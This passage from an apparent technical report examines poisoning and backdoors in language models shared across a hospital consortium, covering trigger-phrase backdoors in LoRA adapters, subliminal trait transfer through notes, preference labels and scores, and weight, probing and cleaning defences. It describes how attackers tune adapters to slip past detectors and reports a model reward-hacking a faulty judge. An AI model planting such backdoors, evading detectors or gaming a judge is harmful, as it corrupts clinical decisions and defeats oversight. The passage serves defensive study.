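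Draganov and colleagues, by contrast, found that doubling the number of poisoned records did not make the poisoning more effective when their share of the dataset stayed at 40%. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

The trigger is the most likely explanation. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor acts only on inputs that contain a rare phrase. Clean records never contain that phrase, so the model learns nothing from them about how to respond to it, however many there are. The preferences in *Phantom Transfer* have no trigger and are spread thinly over thousands of ordinary answers, so training on clean answers to the same kinds of question moves the model back towards its usual behaviour. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

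The evidence that an attack depends on the number of poisoned records is also much broader than the evidence that it depends on their percentage. The evidence for number covers training from scratch and fine-tuning, several models and three kinds of backdoor. The evidence for percentage comes from one student model, one target and datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 records. Draganov and colleagues used only one mixture, half poisoned and half clean, for the version of Phantom Transfer with a trigger, so it is still an open question whether a hidden backdoor of that kind depends on number or percentage.

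Suppose the hospital mixes 5,000 notes from the regional group with 45,000 of its own. If 250 of the supplied notes contain a trigger, all 250 remain in the mixed data, and the backdoor may work as well as before. If all 5,000 have a slight general bias, mixing should weaken it, because they make up only 10% of the data. If the hospital instead used a random 500 of the supplied notes, an average of 25 would contain the trigger, and the supplier's share would fall to about 1%. Capping the number of records from each supplier therefore helps in both cases, but here it would also discard 90% of the notes the hospital wanted from its partner.

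The kind of record also affects how strongly a trait passes to the student. In *Phantom Transfer*, a student trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, named the target more than half of the time. With the same number of answers to moderately open requests, it did so less than 20% of the time. Adding poisoned answers to narrow questions strengthened the effect of the open-ended ones more than adding clean answers did. A supplier's model can probably pass on a trait more easily through a long free-text note than through a one-word answer.

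Training on outside data first and trusted data afterwards may offer some protection. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they did not test a realistic sequence of later training steps. The hospital could train on the supplied notes first and its own afterwards, but it does not know how much of its own data it would need to weaken a backdoor.

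### Useful skill by the same route

The hidden channel can also carry changes the receiver wants. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) uses it for collaborative training. Each participant fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on private data, has the fine-tuned model continue lists of random numbers, and sends only the continuations. A coordinator pools the continuations and trains a fresh copy of the base model on them.

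In one test, three participants had models that favoured cats, pasta and maple trees respectively, and each sent 40,000 number continuations. The combined model kept the three preferences at an average of 94.56%, measured as the increase over the base model in how often it named them. Averaging the participants' adapters instead gave 87.76%. In another test, ten participants trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 10.2% of the test problems before training and 32.2% after training only on the participants' number continuations. Averaging the adapters gave 10.8%, though the participants' own models solved 58.9%.

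The method requires a common base model, and all participants were honest, so any conclusion about a hostile one is an inference. The first test still gives reason to worry. Only one of the three participants had the preference for cats, but the combined model showed it almost as strongly as that participant's own model. A hostile participant could presumably add an unwanted preference in the same way, while the coordinator would see only numbers.

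A network that works like this cannot protect itself by removing hidden signals, because those signals carry the arithmetic skill as well as the love of cats. With ordinary synthetic notes, much of the medical content is in the words, so the hospital could have its own model rewrite them to remove hidden signals and probably keep most of the benefit. Some training methods are also designed to block hidden traits, and these belong with other ways of confining an update.

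### What filters still catch

Most known poisoned data is cruder than this, and filters work well against it. Draganov and colleagues ran their own filters on datasets from earlier attacks. In one dataset, the trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". A simple word count found every poisoned record with no false alarms, and a judge model given no information about the attack also found them all, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. A judge told what to look for caught every poisoned record in four subtler datasets, one of which hid a code in harmless-looking multiple-choice answers. The word count failed completely on another, a set of records about Israeli dishes, so a receiver should use more than one kind of filter.

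Crude poison also tends not to appear in the data that a poisoned model generates for others. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of a model's training data with standard attacks and had the model answer ordinary questions. The poisoned content appeared in at most 1.1% of the answers, and usually in far fewer. A model produces such content when a question contains the trigger or touches on the poisoned topic, which was true of fewer than 1 in 400 questions in the collections they examined. If the regional hospital group unknowingly used a model with a standard backdoor, its chest-pain notes would probably contain few or no visible traces. The notes could still carry the backdoor subliminally to a receiver with the same base model, although the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this takes a lot of text.

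Liang and colleagues then changed the attack so that the poison also appears in answers to unrelated questions. It appeared in up to 88% of the synthetic answers, depending on the variant, and models trained on those answers became poisoned too. But poison that spreads this way is visible text. One detector, which looks for sudden jumps in how predictable the wording is, caught 87% of the poisoned records in the simplest version. When the attacker smoothed the wording around the poison, it caught 29%. It also flagged 13.6% of clean records, which for the hospital would mean losing or rereading 680 of 5,000 clean notes.

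Filtering is still worth doing because it limits the attacks a supplier can use. A supplier that knows the hospital filters its data cannot rely on a strange trigger word or on openly wrong urgency levels, which are the easiest attacks and among the most dependable. It has to use a diffuse signal, which seems to need a large share of the training data and works on only some models and targets.

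## Can a backdoored adapter be found or cleaned before use?

The children's hospital sends its adapter as a file of numbers, so the receiving hospital has no text to filter. It can still analyse the weights, run the adapter on any note, and alter the adapter before using it.

Dong, Xue and colleagues believe that their paper *The Philosopher's Stone*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, was the first study of backdoored adapters for large language models. One of their medical adapters recommended a drug of the attacker's choice in more than 92.5% of cases when the prompt contained the trigger, although they had poisoned only 100 training examples, 1% of the total. On ordinary prompts, GPT-4 and human judges rated their backdoored adapters about as good as clean ones, or better. The researchers tried three defences (analysing the weights, scanning for prompts that set off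 the backdoor, and further training), and none worked fully. They also searched a platform for vulnerability reports and found none about backdoored adapters. This is weak evidence that such adapters are rare, because ordinary users would not notice a working backdoor and so would not report it.

### A couple of dozen poisoned examples

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how few poisoned training examples are needed to backdoor an adapter. The adapters had to recognise prompt injections, texts that try to hijack a language model. The trigger, a citation of an internet standard ("per RFC 8472 section 3.2"), made the adapter classify a malicious text as harmless. Lelle added up to 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and trained adapters for two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. The table shows attack success rates. Where Lelle trained three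 adapters with different random seeds, it shows the average, with the range in brackets for the larger model.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% (3–58%) |
| 10 | 2% | 85% (75–98%) |
| 15 | 31% | 96% (92–100%) |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The larger model needed less poison. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed between 94% and 99% throughout, so a normal quality test would not have revealed the backdoor.

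With few poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate depended heavily on the random seed, which determined which examples Lelle poisoned, the adapter's initial weights and the order of training. With five poisoned examples, the three adapters for the larger model had success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%. A supplier whose data contain a few poisoned examples could therefore send a nearly harmless adapter one month and a dangerous one the next, so the hospital has to check every new version.

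The backdoor also responded to phrases other than the exact trigger. With 50 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen adapter let through 96% of malicious texts that cited other RFC documents in the same form, but only 17% of those that cited other standards. In adapters for another model, Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor responded mainly to the word "per". The two strongest responded in 84% and 90% of cases when the phrase began with those letters, and in 6% and 10% when it did not. A second trigger, a fake administrator's override, still worked after small changes of wording, but other kinds of phrase did not work. In the triage model, a backdoor trained on one clinic's reference code might respond to every code from that clinic, or to an ordinary word next to the code. Either response would make the backdoor easier to find, but the hospital could not predict which words to try.

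### What the weights can reveal

Testing an adapter's weights directly avoids having to guess the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor is often a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, and that learning such a rule concentrates the adapter's update in a few directions.

Their detector first multiplies the two adapter matrices to obtain the update BA. It does this for four matrices in one late layer, all belonging to the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. It then computes the singular values of each update, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, which measure the update's strength along its r independent directions. From these it calculates the largest value σ₁, the overall size √(Σσⱼ²), and two measures of concentration:

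E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ  and  H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ

E is the strongest direction's share of the total strength. H is the entropy, which is high when the strength is evenly spread across directions. Suppose a clean adapter of rank 4 has singular values of 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, and a suspicious one has 7, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 10, but the clean adapter has an E of 30% and an H of 1.38, while the suspicious one has an E of 70% and an H of 0.94. A fifth statistic, kurtosis, shows whether a few entries of the update are far larger than the rest.

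The detector computes five statistics for each of four matrices, giving 20 numbers per adapter. It expresses each number as a distance from the average of a reference collection, and a logistic regression combines these distances into one score. For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a collection of 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to set the regression weights and the threshold for raising an alarm. They then tested the detector on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per family, and it made no mistakes.

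The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters from that model family, but by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. A more serious limit is that the test adapters had the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the reference collection, so the result covers only familiar attacks. The researchers also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector, and they point out that one who did might spread the backdoor over more directions.

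Lelle's measurements only partly support the idea of concentration. They are reported as AUCs, where the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the smaller Qwen model, measures of how far the strongest direction dominates had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, though entropy had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92. The best statistic, which measures how much the update's size varies across the model, separated all 30 backdoored adapters from all 4 clean ones. On the larger model, its AUC fell to 0.65 because the random seed changed the statistic more than the poison did.

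A detector that reads only an adapter's attention matrices could also miss part of the evidence of a backdoor. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter while replacing some of its internal signals with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the signals in one matrix of the feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately, cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same in the attention matrix that Lelle tested never brought the rate below 47%. These results come from a single pair of adapters.

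### Learning from thousands of examples

A developer can train a neural network to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones by their weights, instead of choosing statistics by hand. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 13,300 adapters for this purpose, covering several models, tasks and kinds of attack. Its classifier was right in 98–100% of cases when the test adapters carried the same kind of attack as the training adapters.

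The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained it on one of four attacks on a news-sorting task and tested it on the other three. In eleven of the twelve combinations, accuracy was between 50% (the same as guessing) and 65%. A modified training method that combined three attacks raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%. So variety in the training collection helps a great deal, but this result covers only four attacks on one task. A base model with matrices of a different size also needs a new classifier, although 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test.

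Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains a copy of the classifier and adjusts the adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. They conclude that the attacker gives up a lot by evading detection, because doing so damages the adapter. But in one setting, every backdoored adapter passed the check and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%, while the average attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 46%. Success rates varied so widely that the backdoor must have survived almost intact in some adapters and disappeared in others. An attacker could therefore make several adapters and send one whose backdoor still works.

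### Trying phrases

The receiver can also look for the backdoor by running the model. The hospital could take notes with known urgency levels, put each of 20 phrases in front of every note, and see whether any phrase lowers the urgency the model assigns. Lelle's version of this test measures the average success rate over all phrases, which rises when a backdoor responds to many of them, and the gap between the most effective phrase and that average, which rises when the backdoor responds to only one.

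When the phrases included a few RFC citations but not the trigger itself, each number separated all 30 backdoored adapters for the smaller model from the 4 clean ones. Without any RFC citations, the test found 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the number used, and missed only weak backdoors. The same thresholds also worked for the larger Qwen model and for Llama, where Lelle's best weight statistic had failed, although each of these checks included only one clean adapter. When the trigger was the fake override and the list had no similar phrase, the gap showed no sign of the backdoor.

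Probing therefore carries over better between models, but it depends on a good guess about the trigger. Weight analysis doesn't need that guess, but it needs a reference collection that matches the adapter being checked. Using both is sensible because they can miss different adapters. On the smaller model, the weight statistic caught every backdoor that the probing phrases missed.

### Rejecting the note instead of the adapter

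If a check flags a whole adapter, the hospital must either risk using it or reject it and lose the improvement for children, perhaps because of a false alarm. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each prompt while the adapter is in use.

An adapter first multiplies its input by the matrix A, which produces a few numbers for each word or word fragment. Obidov and colleagues found that a trigger makes these numbers spike at a small number of positions in the text. For each place where the adapter attaches to the model, they calculate

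s = M log(1 + M/ā)

where M is the largest activation in the prompt and ā is the average. The score is high when a spike is both large and isolated. Before deployment, the method runs a set of clean prompts and selects the 5% of attachment points where s varies least. During use, it rejects a prompt if the average score at those points is far above the normal range.

In tests on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger and only a small share of clean ones. The adapters came from a standard benchmark, so their makers had not designed them to avoid the spikes LoRAScan looks for. A false alarm would cause the hospital little trouble, because it could send the rejected note to the incumbent model and keep using the adapter for other notes.

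### Removing, steering and retraining

Cleaning tries to disable the backdoor and keep the useful part of the adapter. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied a method called subspace projection. It measures how the adapter's output changes when someone adds a phrase to a prompt, finds the direction u that accounts for most of this change, and deletes that direction from the matrix B:

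B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, this reduced the attack success rate from 70% to zero on 1,000 prompts, made from 50 instructions with 20 endings each. The defender did not need to know the trigger. Polite endings such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction, because the strongest direction of B dominates the adapter's response to almost any added phrase.

For the same reason, the method also damages clean adapters. Fu and Gao applied it to one that had taught the model to give short answers, 56 characters on average instead of 141. After the projection, the average rose to 119, so about three quarters of the adapter's effect was gone. They recommend screening adapters first and cleaning only the suspicious ones.

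Projection can also fail to remove the backdoor. It had almost no effect on the model Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread over all eight directions of the adapter. That backdoor stopped working only when the researchers scaled the whole adapter down to 30%. In another test, the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a phrase, and 54% of attacks still succeeded after projection.

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, leave the adapter's weights alone and correct the model's internal activity while it runs. They compare the activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the direction associated with refusing, both in the trusted base model and in the model with the adapter. In each of the last eight layers, they then add

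1.1 b + 0.6 o

where b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's direction that is at right angles to b. In tests with five kinds of backdoor and three models, the average attack success rate fell from 74–78% to 39–50%. Accuracy on school mathematics, the adapters' intended task, fell by one to two percentage points. So the patch weakened the backdoors but left many attacks working. It also addresses backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A false urgency level involves no refusal, so there is little reason to expect the method to help with triage.

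Evidence on retraining with clean data is mixed. Sun and colleagues retrained a backdoored adapter for film reviews on 2,500 clean reviews from each of two classes. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 9.8%, and accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.9%. When they also mixed in the base model's original weights, the attack success rate was 7.2% and accuracy was 96.1%. Even without an attack, the model gave the attacker's answer in 4.6% of cases, so little of the backdoor was left. But Huo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data hardly changed their backdoors' success rate, which averaged 73–79% afterwards. The two studies differ in task, type of backdoor and amount of data, and neither isolates the cause of the different results. Li and colleagues also found mixed results across the defences they tested. Success depended on the model and its earlier safety training, and a defence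 built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Can the backdoor come back?

A success rate of zero after cleaning does not prove that the backdoor has gone, because something useful to the attacker can remain in the weights. Fu and Gao trained their cleaned 0.5-billion-parameter model further on five poisoned examples. After one pass through those examples (one epoch), the backdoor worked on all 12 test prompts. The base model without the adapter, given the same training, gave the malicious answer to none of them. The cleaned model also had a much lower first-epoch loss (a measure of error) on the poisoned examples, at 0.40 compared with 2.27 for the base model.

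The practical danger is smaller than this result suggests. All five examples were poisoned, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training on clean notes would revive a backdoor. The untouched base model also gave the malicious answer to all 12 prompts after a second epoch. In this test, the remains of the old backdoor saved only one pass through five examples, so an attacker who can insert poisoned examples into later training has little need for them.

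More thorough cleaning removed that head start. When Fu and Gao deleted six directions from both adapter matrices, one epoch of training no longer restored the backdoor in a test with 50 prompts and three random seeds. Two epochs restored it completely in the 12-prompt test. Adding directions from a trusted clean adapter kept the rate at 43% after two epochs in the 50-prompt test, about the same as for an adapter trained only on 1,000 clean examples. By the third epoch, all of these defences had failed in the 12-prompt test. Fu and Gao also report that LoRA-Patch fails after one epoch, but they tested a version that edits the weights, which is not how Huo and colleagues apply it.

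If the hospital cleans a partner's adapter and later trains on that partner's notes, it gives the partner the access this attack requires. The hospital therefore has to repeat its checks after each round of training, even on models it has already cleaned.

### One bad adapter in a thousand

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 adapters has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of clean adapters. On a public hub with 100,000 adapters, it would flag 95 of the 100 backdoored adapters and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 1 in 22 flagged adapters would have a backdoor. The hub would have to investigate nearly 2,000 clean adapters, often from people it cannot question.

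In a consortium of five partners that each send four adapters a year, the same detector would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years. After an alarm, the hospital could ask the supplier how it trained the adapter, request a new version or train a replacement with it. If the share of bad adapters is the same, only 1 in 22 flagged adapters is bad, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. But nobody knows the share in a consortium, and if it were 1 in 50, about half of the flagged adapters would be bad.

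The consortium has few adapters with which to calibrate a detector. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, the hospital would need to test about 150 clean adapters without a single alarm, and its partners would take seven and a half years to send that many. The hospital can train its own, but they have to resemble the ones it will receive. When Lelle applied thresholds for rank-16 adapters to other ranks, the detector missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Partners can solve this by agreeing on a base model, a rank and training settings, but the agreement would also help a dishonest partner build a copy of the detector.

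### How much a clean result is worth

With the rates in this example, the detector passes 97,902 clean adapters and 5 bad ones. An adapter that passes has about a 1 in 19,600 chance of being bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. If the attacks are unfamiliar and the detector catches only half of them, the chance is 1 in 1,960. If the attackers have adjusted their adapters until a copy of the detector passes them all, the chance is 1 in 980 and the check is useless. The hospital cannot tell from the result which case applies.

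A certificate has to hold for every attack within its stated limits, including those that evade detection. Detection therefore cannot reduce the number of corrupted suppliers that a proof must allow for, and it does not limit the damage done by a bad adapter that passes. It also examines adapters one at a time, so it may miss those that are harmful only in combination. It can still reduce the expected number of bad adapters that reach the triage model, especially those with crude or accidental backdoors.

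## Are labels, preferences and scores safer than data?

A hospital that takes only supervision from its partners keeps control of most of the training text. It can choose every prompt, have its own triage model write every answer, and ask the university clinic only for a grade. The clinic then cannot plant a trigger in the text, because it writes none of it. Experiments from 2026 show that unwanted traits can still reach a model through supervision, even though a grade seems too small to carry more than a judgement of quality. The size of the effect ranges from very large to barely measurable.

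### Answers written by a partner's model

The supplier sends the most information when its model answers the receiver's prompts in full. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, and used it as a teacher. The student was a copy of the original, well-behaved model. The teacher answered harmless prompts on many subjects, and a judge model discarded any answer that looked misaligned (unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful).

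An 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of test questions, compared with 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teacher. This is another case of subliminal learning, and choosing the prompts did not prevent it. The kind of prompt did affect the rate, which was only 25.6% when the prompts were mathematics problems, even though that student trained on six times as many. Answers to a triage prompt that allows only an urgency level may also transmit less of the teacher's behaviour than answers to an open question, but nobody has tested this.

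### Which of two answers is better

A common way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which increases

m = β [log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers to the prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before this stage, and β sets the scale. Training makes the model favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than it did before. If an attacker swaps y⁺ and y⁻, the same training pushes the model towards the worse answer.

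Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, swapped the marks on pairs whose prompts contained a trigger phrase. With 2% of the pairs swapped, a small Qwen model complied with every harmful test request that contained the trigger. Swapping fewer pairs was not enough unless the attacker had also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning stage. Poisoning 0.5% of the examples that teach refusal in that stage (about 23 of 4,500) brought the attack success rate close to 100% with no more than 1% of the pairs swapped.

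The two stages also interacted in tests that used the pairs to train a reward model, a kind of scoring model. Swapping 5% of the reward model's pairs had little effect alone, but the attack succeeded when the language model already had a backdoor from fine-tuning. Clean preference training reduced the success rate of such a backdoor to almost zero. A hospital that tested its model after clean training might think the backdoor had gone, but a later batch of poisoned preferences could bring it back. In these tests one attacker used the same trigger in both stages, so notes and preferences from the same partner need to be checked together.

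Attacks succeeded less often in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), where poisoning 10% of the pairs gave success rates of 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Both models had still learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains a comparison. A model that gives one answer a probability of one in a million and another a probability of one in a billion prefers the first, but will hardly ever produce it. The two papers used different models and training settings, so neither provides a percentage of bad pairs that a receiver can safely accept. More training does not necessarily remove the effect. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), which poisoned 8% of the pairs for a model that reads images and text, the effect lasted through five passes over the data while ordinary accuracy stayed high.

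A clinician could notice a swapped mark, but *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used labels that no reader could call wrong. A student model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge, a copy of the same model, scored each list by how much more probable it became when the judge was instructed to love a certain animal. The researchers marked the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and trained the student on up to 30,000 such pairs. They also trained a second student with all the marks reversed.

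On multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, the first student gave the target a higher probability than the second did in 82% of cases for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas (chance is 50%). The paper counts each pair as one bit, but picking the best and worst of five lists has 20 possible outcomes, which can convey up to about 4.3 bits. The method also needs the judge's internal probabilities. When the judge instead stated in text which of two lists it preferred, the results were weak and often went in the wrong direction. Stated preferences are therefore harder to exploit in this way, but a supplier could compute its labels from probabilities without telling the receiver.

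### Probabilities for the receiver's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. Shah and colleagues tested whether a habit could still pass from teacher to student if they removed its most obvious trace. In one test, they instructed the teacher to answer everything in Hindi and gave the student 50 English prompts. Before each update, they set the teacher's probability for every token in Hindi script to zero and rescaled the others. The teacher could therefore influence the student only through the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

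After 70 training steps, the researchers asked the student 20 new English questions and measured the share of answers in which at least 30% of the characters were in Hindi script. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the share was 83% when they had chosen the prompts on which the instruction most affected the teacher's first token, and 44% when they had chosen prompts at random. For Chinese and a pair of Qwen models, the figures were 25% and 9%, and a Gemma pair showed even less transfer. There was no transfer when the researchers used the prompts on which the instruction least affected the first token, or when the teacher had no instruction.

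If the receiver picks its own prompts, the supplier can't use the stronger version of this attack, but the result for random prompts shows that this may not be enough. A triage model's tendency to underrate chest pain would be much harder to notice than replies in Hindi.

Askin and colleagues reduced the teacher's contribution to one number per token, the probability the teacher gave to the token the student had just written. Their Llama student gave misaligned answers to 67.2% of the test questions, compared with 57.6% when it was trained on the teacher's text. When it was trained on the teacher's full probabilities for teacher-written answers, the rate was 71.5%. So a supplier can influence the student more even when it sends less.

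Checking the text did not prevent misalignment. In a test with a Qwen model, filtering out the student's own misaligned answers before each update (15–20% of the total) left the final misalignment about the same. In another test, the text consisted of correct solutions from a mathematics collection, and the teacher supplied only probabilities. The Llama student's misalignment rate still rose from 6.7% to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher also wrote the solutions. The same form of supervision from well-behaved teachers brought misaligned students almost back to their original behaviour. An organisation that receives this form of supervision needs to know more about the teacher than about the text.

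Shah and colleagues suggest sending only the teacher's most probable token, or its few most probable tokens, because a smaller signal is easier to audit. They expect this to reduce the transfer but did not test it.

### One score for each answer

A university clinic that returns a single number per answer sends less than any of these suppliers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case with two small models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that the researchers had instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, and it scored each list by how probable it found the list. The training method turns each score r into

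A = (r − r̄)/σ

where r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores. It then makes lists with a high A more likely. To a first approximation, one step changes the student's preference for the animal by

ΔB ≈ η Σ Aᵢkᵢ

where η is the step size and kᵢ measures how far making list i more likely moves the student towards the animal. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages:

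- **Emission.** The judge's preference has to affect its scores. Judges favoured invented words containing letters from their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size.
- **Absorption.** The favoured lists have to be ones that move the student towards the animal, which means that A and k have to rise together.
- **Transfer.** The small pushes have to add up over 80 training steps. As the student changes, k changes too, and the push sometimes reverses.
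- **Behaviour.** The shift has to reach the words the student would actually use in an answer.

Each student had a twin trained under a judge with a different favourite animal. In 18 of 46 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of list, the twins moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. The shifts were small, changing the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 2% to 18%. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations and found signs of a change in two, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

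No combination showed reliable transfer when the judge came from the other model family. The 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges also showed no reliable transfer, even when the judge came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still contained the preference, but the lists they favoured were not the ones that shifted the student's preference.

The same process also passed on less innocent traits. When judges that favoured harsh or rude answers scored only meaningless lists, some students trained on those scores described their own manner as harsher or ruder. But the choices implied by the students' probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point, and some students moved in the opposite direction from their judge. Transfer still occurred with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is a standard part of this training, and when ranks replaced scores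 in the two combinations tested. These judges scored how probable a text was, whereas a clinic's scoring model would rate whether the urgency level is right, so the result may not carry over.

A judge model that nobody has tampered with can do more damage through an ordinary fault. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the judge compared each answer with a reference solution. The judge gave credit for empty openings such as "Solution", and the model in training learned to write little else. Someone may also have poisoned a supplier's judge without the supplier's knowledge. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an attack in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model, although the attacker controlled both models.

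### Capping the weight of outside supervision

The simplest limit is to make outside supervision count for less. The hospital can train on its own labelled notes and add the partner's supervision with a small weight λ:

L = L_own + λL_partner

Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, prove how far such a term can move the model's weights. In their method, participants send inputs to their neighbours in a network and get predicted probabilities back. Each participant alternates between a training step on its own labels and a step towards a weighted mixture of its neighbours' predictions. The proof compares the resulting weights θ with the weights ϑ of an imaginary twin that starts from the same point and trains on the same local data in the same order, but learns nothing from the neighbours. After T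 rounds,

‖θ_T − ϑ_T‖ ≤ exp(Σ ηₜβₜ) × Σ η′ₜλₜGₜ

The step sizes for the two kinds of training are η and η′. The proof assumes that, throughout the region that training passes through, the slope of the local loss changes by at most β per unit of movement in the weights, and the slope of the neighbours' loss is at most G.

Suppose both step sizes are 0.001, β is 10, λ is 0.1 and G is 5. After 100 rounds, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.05, so the two models are at most e × 0.05 ≈ 0.14 apart. Halving λ halves this limit. After 1,000 rounds, the sums are 10 and 0.5 and the limit is about 11,000, which is too large to be useful, so the guarantee suits short updates.

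The bound does not require honest neighbours. For a loss based on KL divergence, Lanier and colleagues show that G is at most C√2 M, where C is the number of classes and M limits how strongly the model's outputs respond to its weights. This holds for any probabilities a neighbour sends, because there is a limit to how much two probability distributions can differ. But their experiments used image classifiers that shared their real predictions, and they leave hostile participants to future work.

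The proof also assumes plain gradient steps. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If the partner's loss has its own Adam step, multiplying that loss by 0.1 barely changes the step. The hospital would have to add the two losses before the step, or cap the step.

Another cap limits how often the teacher can replace the student's tokens. In Wei, Wang and colleagues' *SAKI* (2026), the student proposes each token, and a mixture of student and teacher sometimes replaces it. If the mixture's KL divergence from the student is at most ε, the chance of a replacement is at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.02, that limit is 10%, or an average of at most 30 tokens in a 300-token answer. Wei and colleagues use this method to improve mathematical reasoning with honest teachers. The cap limits how much of the training text the teacher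 determines, but the teacher's probabilities still guide training on the tokens that are not replaced.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in decisions

The hospital needs M, as well as the limit on how far the weights move, to work out which decisions could change. With five urgency levels, G = 5 corresponds to an M of about 0.7. A drift of 0.14 can then change the difference between the log-probabilities of two levels by at most √2 × 0.7 × 0.14, or about 0.14. If the model assigns a note 70% on level 2 and 25% on level 3, the difference is 1.03, so the drift cannot change the note's level. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the difference is only 0.04 and the level could change.

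This calculation works only if M holds for the note being assessed. The proof requires M to hold only for the inputs used in distillation, and the model may respond much more strongly to a note with a trigger. No practical method establishes a useful M for a large language model across all possible notes. Without one, a backdoor could always work even if the drift is small, and a large drift may not change any decisions.

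The bound also does not cover influence that bypasses the weights. Lanier and colleagues let neighbours contribute to each prediction after training, so a bad neighbour can alter an answer directly even if the local model has not changed.

### Several teachers

A hospital that asks several partners for the same label can require agreement. Suppose three teachers label 1,000 notes, and the two honest ones agree on 900. Under majority voting, a hostile third teacher cannot change those 900 labels, but it can decide which honest teacher's label wins on the other 100. If the hospital keeps only unanimous labels, the hostile teacher cannot add a wrong label by itself, but it can remove notes from training, such as all those about strokes, by disagreeing on them.

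Averaging scores weakens a preference that only one judge has. When Kim and Choi gave both twins the average of their two judges' scores, the difference between the twins disappeared. This was almost guaranteed, because both twins then received the same scores. The result shows that the signal was in the scores, but not that averaging makes a judge safe. Their results with other model families are more encouraging. Judges built on different models favoured different lists even when they had the same favourite animal, so their hidden preferences may not reinforce one another. Three judges built on the same model would give less protection than three built on different models.

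Weighting teachers by accuracy can undo some of this benefit. In Lanier and colleagues' experiments, one participant with seven neighbours gave most of the weight to two of them. An attacker with an accurate model could be given that much weight.

### The receiver's own labelled cases

Lanier and colleagues also reduce the outside weight when the neighbours do badly on the receiver's own labelled examples:

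λ_eff = λ × min(1, a_peers/(a_own + ε))

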